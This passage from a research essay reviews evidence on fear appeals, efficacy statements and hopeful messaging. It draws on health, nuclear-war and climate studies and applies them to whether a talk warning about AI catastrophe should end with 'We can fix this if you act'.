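| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeal with an efficacy statement, compared with one that lacks it or casts doubt on efficacy | 0.79 | 79 |

The last two results are much larger than the 0.22 gap between the two kinds of message in Tannenbaum's analysis, and they come from better-designed comparisons. The colleague could reasonably cite them as the best evidence that efficacy statements work.

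But these experiments probably overstate how much his closing line would add. In many of them, the low-efficacy group read that the remedy was poor or difficult, so the effect size combines the benefit of encouragement with the harm of discouragement. A trial that compared a drug with a mild poison would exaggerate the drug's benefits in the same way. If the researcher left out "We can fix this if you act", she might say nothing about action or give a modest, truthful account of it, but she doesn't plan to tell people that writing letters is pointless.

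### Response efficacy or self-efficacy?

Earlier meta-analyses had mostly combined statements about response efficacy with statements about self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín set out to separate the two, using 158 comparisons from 84 manuscripts, with 19,736 people. They looked only at intentions and behaviour, and 80% of the messages were about health.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they included response efficacy statements, which tell people that the recommended action works. Fear appeals with these statements had an average *d* of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those without. Self-efficacy statements made no noticeable difference, with an average of 0.29 for messages that included them and 0.31 for messages that didn't. The results were similar in direct comparisons, where adding response efficacy statements alone produced a *d* of 0.73 and adding both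 kinds produced 0.81, a difference well within chance. Bigsby and Albarracín advised campaigners to "always include positive response efficacy information."

The finding about self-efficacy is less secure than the one about response efficacy, because experimenters have seldom tested self-efficacy statements by themselves. Of the 44 comparisons in which the message included assurances that people could carry out the recommended response, 37 also included assurances that the response would work, and only seven used self-efficacy statements alone. Only one study, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied the two kinds of statement independently.

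Wurtele and Maddux urged women to exercise. Some of their messages said that exercise prevents heart attacks, some said that people have a natural urge to be active and would find it easy to start, some said both and some said neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated how much a stronger warning about the women's own risk raised their intentions in each case:

| Efficacy statements in the message | Effect of the stronger warning (*d*) |
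|---|---|
| Neither kind | 1.42 |
| Self-efficacy only | −0.11 |
| Response efficacy only | 0.75 |
| Both kinds | 1.22 |

The warning had its largest effect when the message contained no efficacy statement, the opposite of what the popular rule implies. The women may have already believed exercise was good for them and needed only a reason to start. The result could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from 40 women. Either way, the only experiment that separates the two kinds of statement is too small and too odd to show which matters more.

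Other reviewers have ranked self-efficacy first. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* summarises six meta-analyses and concludes that information about coping, meaning response efficacy "and especially self-efficacy", matters more than threatening information. Bigsby and Albarracín themselves cite a meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues that seems to agree. Programmes that raised belief in response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.38 on intentions and behaviour, while those that also raised self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98.

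These conclusions can be reconciled. Sheeran's team selected programmes that had succeeded in changing people's beliefs, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín classified messages by their content. Confidence in one's own ability may matter a great deal but be hard to produce with a message. A smoker who has failed to quit four times won't gain much confidence from reading that she can do it. She may be more willing to believe that quitting would protect her lungs, because her experience doesn't contradict it. Bigsby and Albarracín similarly suggest that the self-efficacy messages in these experiments may have been weaker than the response efficacy messages.

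They also separated messages that said nothing about response efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. In the 17 comparisons where a fear appeal included a negative statement about response efficacy, the average *d* was 0.23, meaning that people who read such a message were somewhat more inclined to follow its advice than people who read a milder message or none. These messages did not differ significantly from those that left response efficacy out, although the EPPM implies that they should do especially badly.

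Bigsby and Albarracín urged caution because the result rests on only 17 of 158 comparisons, and they wanted more research before anyone drew conclusions. They suggested that the frightening messages might have been better written than the milder ones in other ways, which would make them look effective despite the discouragement. Alternatively, any mention of efficacy, even a negative one, might prompt people to think about what they could do. The results of Wong and Cappella and of Smerecnik and Ruiter also call for caution, since in both cases the warning had little or no benefit once it cast doubt on the remedy.

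This small body of evidence matters to the researcher because true statements can count as negative. One of Bigsby and Albarracín's examples, "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV", is true. An audience might react in much the same way to a truthful statement that a huge campaign would only lower the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 55%. If the figure of 0.23 holds up, a warning can include such a statement and still have an effect, but if the individual experiments are a better guide, the statement could remove most of that effect.

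### The dispute over Kok's article

In a 2018 article whose title described belief in fear appeals as false, Gerjo Kok and four colleagues argued that a threatening message has no effect, or may backfire, unless people have both high self-efficacy and high response efficacy. Their claim covers the strong hypothesis and the most pessimistic form of the weak one. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published commentaries on the article. Kok's group had accused others of ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence, and one commentator, Ron Borland, reversed the wording of their title to write of misinterpreting theory and ignoring evidence.

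Some of the people in the dispute had already produced rival meta-analyses. Peters and Ruiter, who were among Kok's co-authors in 2018, had worked with him on the analysis of the six behavioural studies. Albarracín, who co-wrote one of the commentaries, had worked on the analysis of 248 samples. Much of the argument was about the frightening pictures that many countries print on cigarette packets. Brewer, Hall and Noar argued in their commentary that the pictures increase quitting.

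When Kok's group replied to the commentaries, they found considerable agreement. Everyone thought that smokers deserved the best help available, that perceived risk is only one of many influences on behaviour, and that threatening messages have at best small effects on people with low efficacy unless something else raises it. Brewer and his co-authors, for instance, accepted that warnings would probably work better with a self-efficacy message. The two sides still disagreed about what happens to people whose efficacy stays low, and about what counts as evidence.

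The second disagreement explains much of the first. Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, which left six. Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted experiments that varied only fear, and counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. The stricter rules give a cleaner test of the theory, but six studies are too few to estimate an interaction precisely. The looser rules give a much more reliable average, though mostly for what people say after reading a message. Neither analysis is a complete answer, and the weak hypothesis is the one that both sets of results support.

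 Both also leave out much of what happens outside the laboratory.

Smokers and the researcher's audience have different doubts, which affects how she should read the consensus. Most smokers presumably know that quitting would protect them but doubt that they can do it, so a cigarette packet can help by printing a helpline number. People who hear a talk about AI know that they can write a letter but doubt that it will matter.

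*Sixty years of fear appeal research* recommends considering methods other than fear appeals. Health campaigners can often use other methods because most people have already heard that smoking, for example, is dangerous. This is harder when the audience has not yet heard about the danger.

### From intentions to behaviour

Most of this research measures what people say they will do, and the gap between that and what they do is clearest in research on vaccination. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 studies with about 27,000 participants, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

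Of the 38 studies that measured people's intention to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals significantly increased it, and four found negligible or negative effects. In one of those four, Chinese adults who saw COVID-19 posters with a fear appeal were less inclined to get vaccinated than those who saw posters without one. So fear appeals sometimes backfire, even though their average effect in the large meta-analyses is positive.

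Counting significant results in this way can make fear appeals look weaker than they are. The smallest study had 75 participants, and a study that small would usually miss an effect as small as Tannenbaum's average of 0.29. More than half of the studies also drew on theories of framing. Such studies typically compare a message about the risks of refusing a vaccine with one about the benefits of having it, rather than comparing a warning with no warning.

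In one result from the review, Nan and colleagues found that messages about losses raised intentions to vaccinate more than messages about gains when people thought the vaccine was not very effective. This runs against the popular rule, and the EPPM suggests that low efficacy should weaken the more threatening message.

Limbu and Huhmann also cite earlier meta-analyses in which intentions explained only 28% of the variation in behaviour, and a moderate-to-large change in intentions led to a small-to-moderate change in behaviour. If the same holds here, the effect on actions such as posting a letter would be considerably smaller than the 0.79 from Bigsby and Albarracín's direct comparisons.

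A warning can also frighten people without having much effect on what they think or do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments on road safety and found that threatening messages made people much more afraid, with a correlation of 0.64. But in Tannenbaum's 27 samples on safe driving, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

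More recent work has not replaced these meta-analyses. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 results on "threatening language" in health messages, meaning language that threatens the reader's freedom, such as an order to do something. The results are relevant to whether the researcher should say "you must write" or "you could write", but not to the two efficacy hypotheses.

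### What this means for premises 1 and 2

The colleague's first premise was that warnings fail or backfire unless they give people reason to believe in an effective response. The claim about backfiring is probably false as a general rule. Warnings without efficacy statements have a small positive effect on average, and even the meta-analysis most favourable to the EPPM did not establish that they do harm.

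The claim that such warnings fail is harder to judge, because an audience may have hope even when the message contains no efficacy statement. Someone who reads a warning about tetanus that doesn't mention how well the vaccine works probably assumes that it works. The figure of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence about people who have no reason to believe in any remedy. The experiments that deliberately cast doubt on the remedy test this more directly, and in several of them the warning had no effect or a slightly negative one. Premise 1 is most plausible for an audience that has already decided nothing can be done, and much less plausible for people who are hearing about the danger for the first time and assume that governments could deal with it.

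The second premise, that efficacy statements fix the problem, has better support. Experiments that randomly assigned people to different accounts of the same remedy found sizeable effects, at least on intentions. The colleague therefore has good reason to think that some efficacy statement would improve the talk. He has less reason to prefer a bold statement to a modest one, because these experiments usually compared an efficacy statement with no such statement or with a discouraging one.

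Response efficacy statements, which tell people that an action works, have the best evidence behind them, but the researcher finds them the hardest to make. She can truthfully tell her audience that writing to a representative takes ten minutes and hand out a template, but that is a self-efficacy statement, and Bigsby and Albarracín found an added benefit only from response efficacy statements. Wiblin can follow their advice sincerely because he believes that public pressure would work. The researcher expects much less from it, so an honest response efficacy statement from her would have to be modest.

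## Do the findings hold for dangers no individual can avert?

Most experiments on fear appeals dealt with personal health, so they can't establish premise 3, that the findings hold for AI catastrophe. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, whether or not anyone else does. A letter asking a legislator to support an AI treaty protects people only if many others write too, legislators respond, and the treaty works.

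### Three questions about a letter

For a vaccine, response efficacy comes down to whether it prevents the disease. For a letter, it depends on the answers to three questions.

| Question | A listener's doubt about writing a letter | Equivalent doubt about a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Does my act affect the group's effort? | "One more letter won't matter." | None |
| Does the group's effort change policy? | "The government will ignore us." | None |
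| Does the policy reduce the danger? | "Other countries will cheat on the treaty." | "The vaccine doesn't work." |

Two speakers can agree about how much a campaign would achieve while disagreeing about these questions. Suppose the researcher thinks a very large campaign has a one in four chance of winning a treaty, and that the treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 40%. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by five percentage points, which gives her figure of 55%:

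0.25 × (60 − 40) = 5

Another speaker might think that the campaign is sure to win a treaty but that the treaty would lower the risk only to 55%. "We can fix this if you act" would be too strong for either this speaker or the researcher. But the researcher could truthfully say that a treaty would make a big difference, and the other speaker could truthfully say that politicians listen.

If the campaign takes a million letters and each contributes equally, one letter lowers the risk by only one in 20 million. But the catastrophe would kill about eight billion people, so the same letter saves 400 lives on average. Someone who cares about other people could therefore have a strong reason to write it, but they would have almost no reason to write it for their own protection, which is the motive the EPPM was built around.

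### Fear appeals about the environment

Bigsby and Albarracín broke down their meta-analysis by topic. Fear appeals about environmental and social concerns had an average *d* of only 0.06, based on 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. The average was 0.31 across all topics and 0.55 for cancer. With a *d* of 0.06, only about 52 of 100 people who saw the fear appeal would score above the comparison group's midpoint.

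The averages for dental hygiene (0.10) and driving (0.13) were also low, even though people can do a lot to protect their own teeth, so a low average for a collective danger doesn't show that fear appeals fail because the danger is collective. When Bigsby and Albarracín adjusted for the efficacy information in the messages, environmental topics did about as well as dental hygiene, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.22 to 0.21) was wide enough to include a real advantage or disadvantage.

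The topic of a message also doesn't show what kind of action it recommends. A warning about pollution might ask people to recycle or to lobby their government. Testing whether efficacy statements matter for collective dangers would require dividing the 11 comparisons again, into messages with and without such statements, which would leave too few in each group to answer the question.

### Nuclear war

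Nuclear war is a closer match for AI catastrophe, because no ordinary person can prevent it alone and nobody has lived through a full-scale one. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of American adults. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Yet most people did not write letters, join organisations or sign petitions about the issue.

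One explanation, based on the EPPM, is that these people saw a terrible threat with no remedy and controlled their fear by not thinking about it. Fiske was more cautious, pointing out that most people do little about any political issue, and that their inaction was not irrational if they were right that activism would have no effect.

Anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in that they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens working together could help prevent it. They did not expect to survive a nuclear war. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nobody could prevent a nuclear war but they could live through it. Both groups did what they thought would work, as the EPPM would predict.

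Fiske also describes a study in which Wolf, Gregory and Stephan applied protection motivation theory to anti-nuclear activity. People had stronger intentions to get involved if they thought nuclear war was both severe and likely. Intentions were also stronger among those who felt politically capable and believed that political action works. These are correlations, though, and the confidence may come from taking part.

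In November 1983, American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. It did not address whether political action could prevent such an attack, so it resembled a fear appeal without a recommendation. Viewers found it frightening and depressing, and people reported feeling more hopeless afterwards whether or not they had watched it. About a dozen studies found no change in people's views on nuclear policy, and Congress did not receive large numbers of letters. Some people did contact anti-nuclear groups, mainly for information.

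The film therefore seems to have made people more hopeless without making them avoid the subject, which counts against the strong efficacy hypothesis. It also did little to mobilise them, as the weak hypothesis predicts. This is only rough evidence, because the publicity around the film affected people who hadn't seen it, and nobody broadcast a version with an efficacy statement for comparison.

In 1989, McClenney and a colleague published an experiment comparing frightening material about nuclear war, material meant to raise people's sense of efficacy, and plain information. Men who received the frightening material were less likely to take political action than other men, while women who received it were more likely to act. If this result is right, fear backfired with men. Tannenbaum and colleagues likewise found that fear appeals worked better in samples with a higher proportion of women,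 but found no reliable backfire.

Fiske recommended that frightening messages include actions that people see as politically effective and within their ability. Yet she had also written that "no one really knows" whether citizen action helps to prevent nuclear war, so she was advising others to encourage a belief in efficacy that she considered neither proved nor disproved. The researcher is in a slightly different position because she has a low estimate of what political action would achieve.

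### Which political efficacy statements change people's minds?

Climate researchers have tested efficacy statements about political action more directly. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, randomly assigned 1,426 Americans to seven groups. Six groups read an invented news story about the harm climate change would do, and the seventh read nothing. Each story included an encouraging or discouraging passage about one of three things:

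- **Internal efficacy:** whether ordinary people are able to take political action on climate change.
- **External efficacy:** whether the government responds to public demands for action.
- **Response efficacy:** whether government policies would prevent the harm.

Internal efficacy is close to self-efficacy. External efficacy is about whether the group's effort changes policy. Hart and Feldman use "response efficacy" only for whether the policy reduces the danger. None of the stories directly addressed whether one person's action affects the group's effort.

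The table shows how strongly people held each belief, from 1 to 7, after reading either nothing or a story about that kind of efficacy. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that read nothing.

| Belief | Read nothing | Encouraging story | Discouraging story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficacy | 4.51 | 4.87* | 4.37 |
| External efficacy | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.02* |
| Response efficacy | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.54 |

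Reading that many people can take political action made readers more confident that they could do so themselves. But reading that the government listens, or that its policies would work, did not significantly change their beliefs about either. This weakens the case for hopeful framing, because "We can fix this if you act" depends on those two claims.

Unlike the research on health messages, Hart and Feldman's experiment favoured telling people that they can carry out the action, which the researcher can do truthfully.

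People who scored higher on any of the three beliefs had stronger intentions to contact officials, protest, sign petitions, volunteer or donate. Each extra point of response efficacy was associated with 0.37 more points of intention on a seven-point scale. But the stories changed these beliefs so little that they could hardly change intentions through them. The encouraging story about internal efficacy raised intentions by only 0.09 points through its effect on that belief.

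Discouraging stories did not make people less willing to act either. By the sum of Hart and Feldman's estimates, people who read that the government was ignoring the public were about 0.1 points more willing to act than people who read nothing, a difference well within chance. Their lower faith in the government slightly reduced their intentions to act, but something else offset this, possibly the description of climate damage, which the group that read nothing did not see.

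Markowitz, Slovic and Slovic (2025), in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, tested an edit much like the colleague's. They used a chatbot to make the conclusion of a grim report by climate scientists more encouraging while changing as few words as possible. The chatbot changed the closing statement that humanity's future "hangs in the balance" to one that it "rests in our capable hands".

In Markowitz and colleagues' first experiment, with 403 Americans, the new wording strengthened Democrats' intentions to act and their belief that action would help, but made no significant difference among Republicans. In the second experiment, with 702 people, the differences between versions were not significant overall. The researchers thought that views on climate change might be too entrenched for a few words to shift, or that the edits might have been too weak. A single encouraging line at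 the end of a talk could also be too weak.

### Do people act on these messages?

Intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljić, 2025) measured both in two online experiments, using messages from invented campaign groups. The first experiment, on plastic waste, had 685 participants aged 18 to 30. The second, on school supplies for poor children, had 852 participants, all women. The messages credited success to one person, to young people or women as a group, or to the organisation. A comparison group saw no message.

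The messages about one person and about a group raised participants' sense of efficacy in both experiments. The message about one person raised self-efficacy by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 12. The kinds of efficacy rose together, so a story about one person also increased confidence in the group and the organisation. Anspach and Draguljić suggested that people may care more about whether something can be done than about who can do it.

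At the end, participants could sign a petition, ask for information about volunteering or donate part of their $1 payment. Greater efficacy rarely led to any of these actions. In the experiment with women, those with more self-efficacy were more likely to sign the petition, and those with more confidence in women as a group were more likely to donate. In the experiment with young people, no kind of efficacy clearly increased real support.

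All three messages about plastic waste seemed to discourage action. Leaving aside any effect through efficacy, they reduced requests for volunteering information by 8 to 10 percentage points. Readers may have felt that a successful campaign could manage without them, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Anspach and Draguljić cite earlier research by van Zomeren and others in which belief in the group's power (group efficacy) increased people's engagement with collective problems, while self-efficacy alone had no effect. In their own experiments, however, self-efficacy predicted intentions more consistently than group efficacy did.

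The largest test so far gives efficacy messages more support. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. One of the most effective combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign, had helped get climate policies into law, and said that taking action could make people happier and help them connect deeply with others.

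People who saw this message scored 10 percentage points higher than those who saw no message on public advocacy, such as joining marches and sharing information (*d* = 0.30). They scored 6 points higher on political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives (*d* = 0.16). Follow-up experiments suggested that neither part of the message worked as well alone.

A message that paired threat and injustice with efficacy did less well, although it was the closest to a standard fear appeal. The threat may not be the reason, because the two messages also differed in their examples, their emotional appeals and what they asked participants to write about.

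Goldwert and colleagues also let participants write letters to their representatives, which the experimenters delivered. About 41% of those who saw no message wrote a letter. The most effective message presented protecting the environment as patriotic and raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the proportion from 41% to about 47%. The message that most increased donations appealed to the purity of America's natural places. The best messages for these two demanding actions therefore appealed more to people's values and identity than to efficacy. People may write a letter because it seems right or fits who they are, even if they doubt that it will achieve much.

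There is also reason to be careful with survey questions about efficacy. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested another 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Thirteen raised people's ratings of how much their actions would help, including several that gave no information about impact. Writing a letter to a future generation was among the most effective. Ratings that rise after such an exercise may partly measure how much people care.

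In *Evidence for Motivated Control*, Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues (2025) found that people who were more distressed about climate change also tended to have stronger efficacy beliefs and do more about it. One explanation is that people who feel threatened are motivated to believe they have some control. If so, frightened listeners might develop some hope without being given a hopeful message, though a correlation can't establish that.

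### How much applies to AI?

People warning about AI lack some of the evidence that climate campaigners can use. They can point to movements that have changed policy on other issues, as Goldwert's message did with the Sunrise Movement, but not to a treaty that has prevented an AI catastrophe. To persuade people that a policy would reduce the danger, they have to explain how it would work, as Wiblin did, and an audience may find that less convincing than a track record.

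People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which affects who is likely to feel helpless. Americans in the studies Fiske reviewed mostly thought nuclear war fairly unlikely and seldom worried about it. A listener who thinks the same about AI has little fear to control, and telling her that letters work won't give her a reason to write one. The colleague's concern applies mainly to people who accept the warning, such as those in the Harvard audience who came to think a catastrophe more likely than not.

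People who accept a warning about AI still have to decide what to do, and there is no agreed remedy. Anti-nuclear campaigners could ask for a freeze that three-quarters of the public already supported, and Hart and Feldman's stories named a carbon tax or investment in renewable energy. Someone who hears "We can fix this if you act" in a talk about AI may not know whether to ask for a treaty, a pause or stricter safety tests, and can't judge whether a policy would work without knowing what it is.

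Efficacy statements about AI might have more effect than those about climate change. Hart and Feldman suggested that years of news coverage and political conflict had made beliefs about climate change hard to shift. If people have thought less about whether governments can control AI, one talk might change their minds more easily, though a later speaker who disagreed might also change them back.

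Premise 3 is therefore only partly right. People who believe that political action works are more likely to intend to take it, on both nuclear war and climate change, and the same is probably true for AI. But the evidence that a sentence or two can create that belief is weak, and the evidence that it leads to real action is weaker. The *d* of 0.79 for adding efficacy statements to frightening messages, most of them about health, is a poor guide to the effect of the colleague's closing line. A better guide is the 0.16 for political advocacy in Goldwert's experiment, and even that came from one of the best of 17 messages, which described a real victory and was compared with no message.

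## Does hope motivate people or reassure them?

"We can fix this if you act" would give the researcher's talk a cheerful ending as well as an efficacy statement.

A message can have either a hopeful tone or efficacy information without the other. The table gives four possible endings for the talk.

| | With efficacy information | Without efficacy information |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopeful tone** | "A treaty would make us much safer, letters can help to win one, and I think we'll get there." | "People have come through dark times before, and I believe we'll come through this." |
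| **Bleak tone** | "We'll probably fail. A treaty would still improve our chances, and letters can help to win one." | "We're running out of time, and I expect this to end badly." |

A hopeful ending may cheer people up, but without efficacy information it gives them no reason to act, for example by writing a letter. Efficacy information gives them a reason even when the ending is bleak, though they may be left miserable. Experiments seldom separate hopeful tone from efficacy information. Goldwert and colleagues analysed their message about collective efficacy and the emotional rewards of taking part, and found signs that it worked mainly by strengthening people's efficacy beliefs.

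Most of the evidence on hopeful tone comes from research on climate communication, where researchers still disagree about its effects. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes some scholars who worry that warnings alone make people feel helpless, and others who worry that people become complacent if they lose sight of the threat.

### The case for hope

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally did not make people feel personally engaged. Unthreatening images that connected with people's everyday emotions and concerns tended to engage them most.

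These results favour a milder tone, but not necessarily a hopeful one. A photograph of a local river can be unthreatening without suggesting that anyone will solve the problem.

Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* that people might refuse to believe a dire message because many of them think of the world as just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that ruins innocent people conflicts with that belief, and one way to remove the conflict is to decide the catastrophe isn't real.

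The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which participants first rated their agreement with statements about whether the world is just, such as "by and large, people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half of them read a version that ended with apocalyptic warnings, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technologies that could reduce carbon emissions. The apocalyptic ending made people who believed in a just world more sceptical about global warming, while the ending about solutions did not.

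An AI catastrophe would be about as unjust as an event can be, since it would kill infants and people who had never heard of AI. Some of the researcher's listeners might reject her warning for that reason. But the two endings in the experiment differed in information as well as tone, so we can't tell from the results which mattered. The hopeful version also left out the apocalyptic warnings, whereas the colleague wants to keep the researcher's warning and add a line.

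Lower scepticism doesn't guarantee more action. A reader who learned about promising technologies could accept that global warming is real but conclude that engineers have it under control.

There is some evidence that optimism affects behaviour. *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, a 2022 experiment, found that optimistic messages made people more optimistic and led them to do more for the environment. Its results are more encouraging than those of most experiments on hope.

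### How good news can make people complacent

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would encourage people to do more. They had 431 participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions.

People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk from climate change than those who read the pessimistic one, and they were less distressed about it. They were also less motivated to help reduce it. The optimistic message did not increase their sense of efficacy, although supporters of hopeful messages had predicted that it would. Hornsey and Fielding's explanation is a chain:

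hopeful news → lower perceived risk → less distress → less motivation to act

Similarly, a patient whose cough is clearing up may wrongly conclude that she no longer needs her antibiotics and stop taking them.

Witte's critical value (efficacy minus threat) can't distinguish this kind of reassurance from motivation. The imaginary listener who heard the bleak draft scored 12 for efficacy and 26 for threat. Suppose a soothing ending lowered her threat score to 10 and left her efficacy score unchanged:

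12 − 10 = +2

She reached the same value after the rousing promise about letters, but here she reaches it because she has stopped worrying, so Witte's theory predicts she will do little.

Hornsey and Fielding also surveyed 574 people. Those with stronger negative emotions about climate change were much more motivated to act and had a greater sense of efficacy, whereas hope was much more weakly related to both. People can therefore be distressed and still have a sense of efficacy, contrary to the colleague's view that frightened listeners feel helpless.

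The experiment has two limits as evidence against his advice. First, it found that good news motivated people less than bad news did, which doesn't show that good news motivates people less than reading nothing. Second, the good news was about progress that had already happened. "We can fix this if you act" makes success depend on the listener, so it should be less reassuring, unless she mainly remembers an expert saying "We can fix this".

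Young people interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* disagreed about hope in a similar way. One thought that people who hear a hopeful message "probably feel less inclined to make changes themselves". Another wanted more positive news and asked why anyone should keep trying when "all I see is the bad stuff". Both may be right, because the second was talking about someone already making an effort who needs a reason to continue.

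### What people are hopeful about

Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) distinguished constructive hope from false hope in their survey research, *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*. They first asked Americans who believed in global warming what, if anything, made them hopeful that it could be reduced. Of the 435 who answered, 17% said they weren't hopeful, 16% mentioned people's efforts, 15% growing awareness and 9% nature or God.

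Marlon and colleagues then turned the answers into statements and put them to 1,310 people in a second survey. They also divided doubt into constructive doubt, which is doubt that people will do enough, and fatalistic doubt, which is the belief that nothing people do can help. The table shows how each belief correlated with support for climate policies and intentions to take political action.

| Belief | Example of a statement | Correlation with support and intentions |
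|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "Humanity will rise to the occasion" | Positive, up to 0.22 |
| Constructive doubt | "Most people are unwilling to take individual action" | Positive, 0.14 to 0.20 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | Negative, −0.30 or stronger |
| Fatalistic doubt | "It's already too late to do anything" | Negative, −0.30 or stronger |

False hope and fatalistic doubt were strongly correlated (0.64). Although one is cheerful and the other grim, both imply that people have no useful part to play. Constructive hope and constructive doubt also differ in mood, but people who held either tended to be more engaged. In this survey, whether a belief left people something to do mattered more than whether it was hopeful.

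Constructive hope was also more strongly associated with political intentions among people with more constructive doubt. The most engaged people seem to have thought that humanity could solve the problem but wasn't doing enough.

The researcher's own doubt is constructive if she thinks a treaty would work but governments probably won't sign one. It is closer to fatalistic if she thinks even a treaty would hardly lower the risk.

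Maria Ojala had already found the same difference between two kinds of hope when she surveyed high-school students in Sweden. Students who were hopeful because they believed people could deal with climate change did more for the environment, while those who were hopeful because they denied that the problem was serious did less.

*Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 46 studies that includes Ojala's results. "Hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium", is hope that makes people feel better but leaves them passive. Hope about actions that people could take, alone or with others, had a correlation of 0.40 with engagement, which included behaviour, intentions and support for policies. The correlation was −0.40 for hope based on denial and only 0.13 for hope about climate change in general.

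Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers worded their questions. Marlon's statements about false hope began "We don't need to worry about global warming", and anyone who agrees with that will be less likely to support climate policies. The negative correlation may therefore reflect a lack of concern more than an effect of hope.

Action can also produce hope, and some people act without it. Marlon and colleagues describe interviews at a climate march in which some people said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many others had come. Other marchers still had no hope and were there out of a sense of duty.

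### What happens when experimenters raise hope

Experiments avoid this problem, and their effects are much smaller. Geiger and colleagues found 33 attempts to raise hope about climate change, most of them short messages. The comparison group usually read something neutral. On average, the attempts increased engagement by a *d* of 0.08, so about 53 of 100 people who received one would score above the comparison group's median.

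Results differed by type of message:

| What people received | Number tested | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message that society can address climate change | 12 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| A message that the individual can make a difference | 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
| A message that conditions can stay as they are if people act | 3 | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 |
| Training or a simulation | 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.68 |

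"We can fix this" resembles the first type, which had almost no effect. Adding "if you act" brings it closer to the second type, which looks more promising, but the evidence for that type comes from only two tests.

The third type should worry people who write about AI. Climate campaigners can offer clean air and cheap energy as well as safety, but the hope in a warning about AI catastrophe is often just that people will stay alive and in control, which is a promise to preserve the status quo. Three tests are too few to establish that such promises discourage people, and the result could be due to chance.

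The largest effect came from activities that took far longer than a closing line, such as a training programme for environmental educators. Those two studies compared people's answers before and after the activities, without a control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

Hope itself may not have caused the successes. The messages raised hope moderately (*d* = 0.31), but those that raised it more did not produce more engagement once Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual result. A message may make people hopeful and separately give them a reason to act. Only three of the 24 experiments measured engagement any later than immediately after the message, although helping people persevere is one of the main things hope might do.

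### Emotion and action

The effect of a gloomy message also depends on what the experimenters measure. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention aimed to produce negative emotions about climate change. The control group read a literary passage.

The negative message increased the proportion of people willing to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest increase of the 11. It worked even on many people who doubted climate change, but it reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change.

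Participants could also plant real trees by doing a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight. None of the 11 interventions led people to plant more trees than the control group, and the negative message seemed to make them plant fewer. The decrease may be partly because the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so those participants had already spent more time on the survey.

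A single experiment could therefore support opposite conclusions about fear, depending on the researcher's goal. A dark message may get people to talk about AI but could make sceptical listeners less willing to support a treaty. Neither result shows that a hopeful message would get more people to do something demanding.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

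*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a more emotional message would do better. The experiment assigned American parents to read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some read a factual report. Others read a letter that an AI model had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or in the voice of their own child, using the child's name and age.

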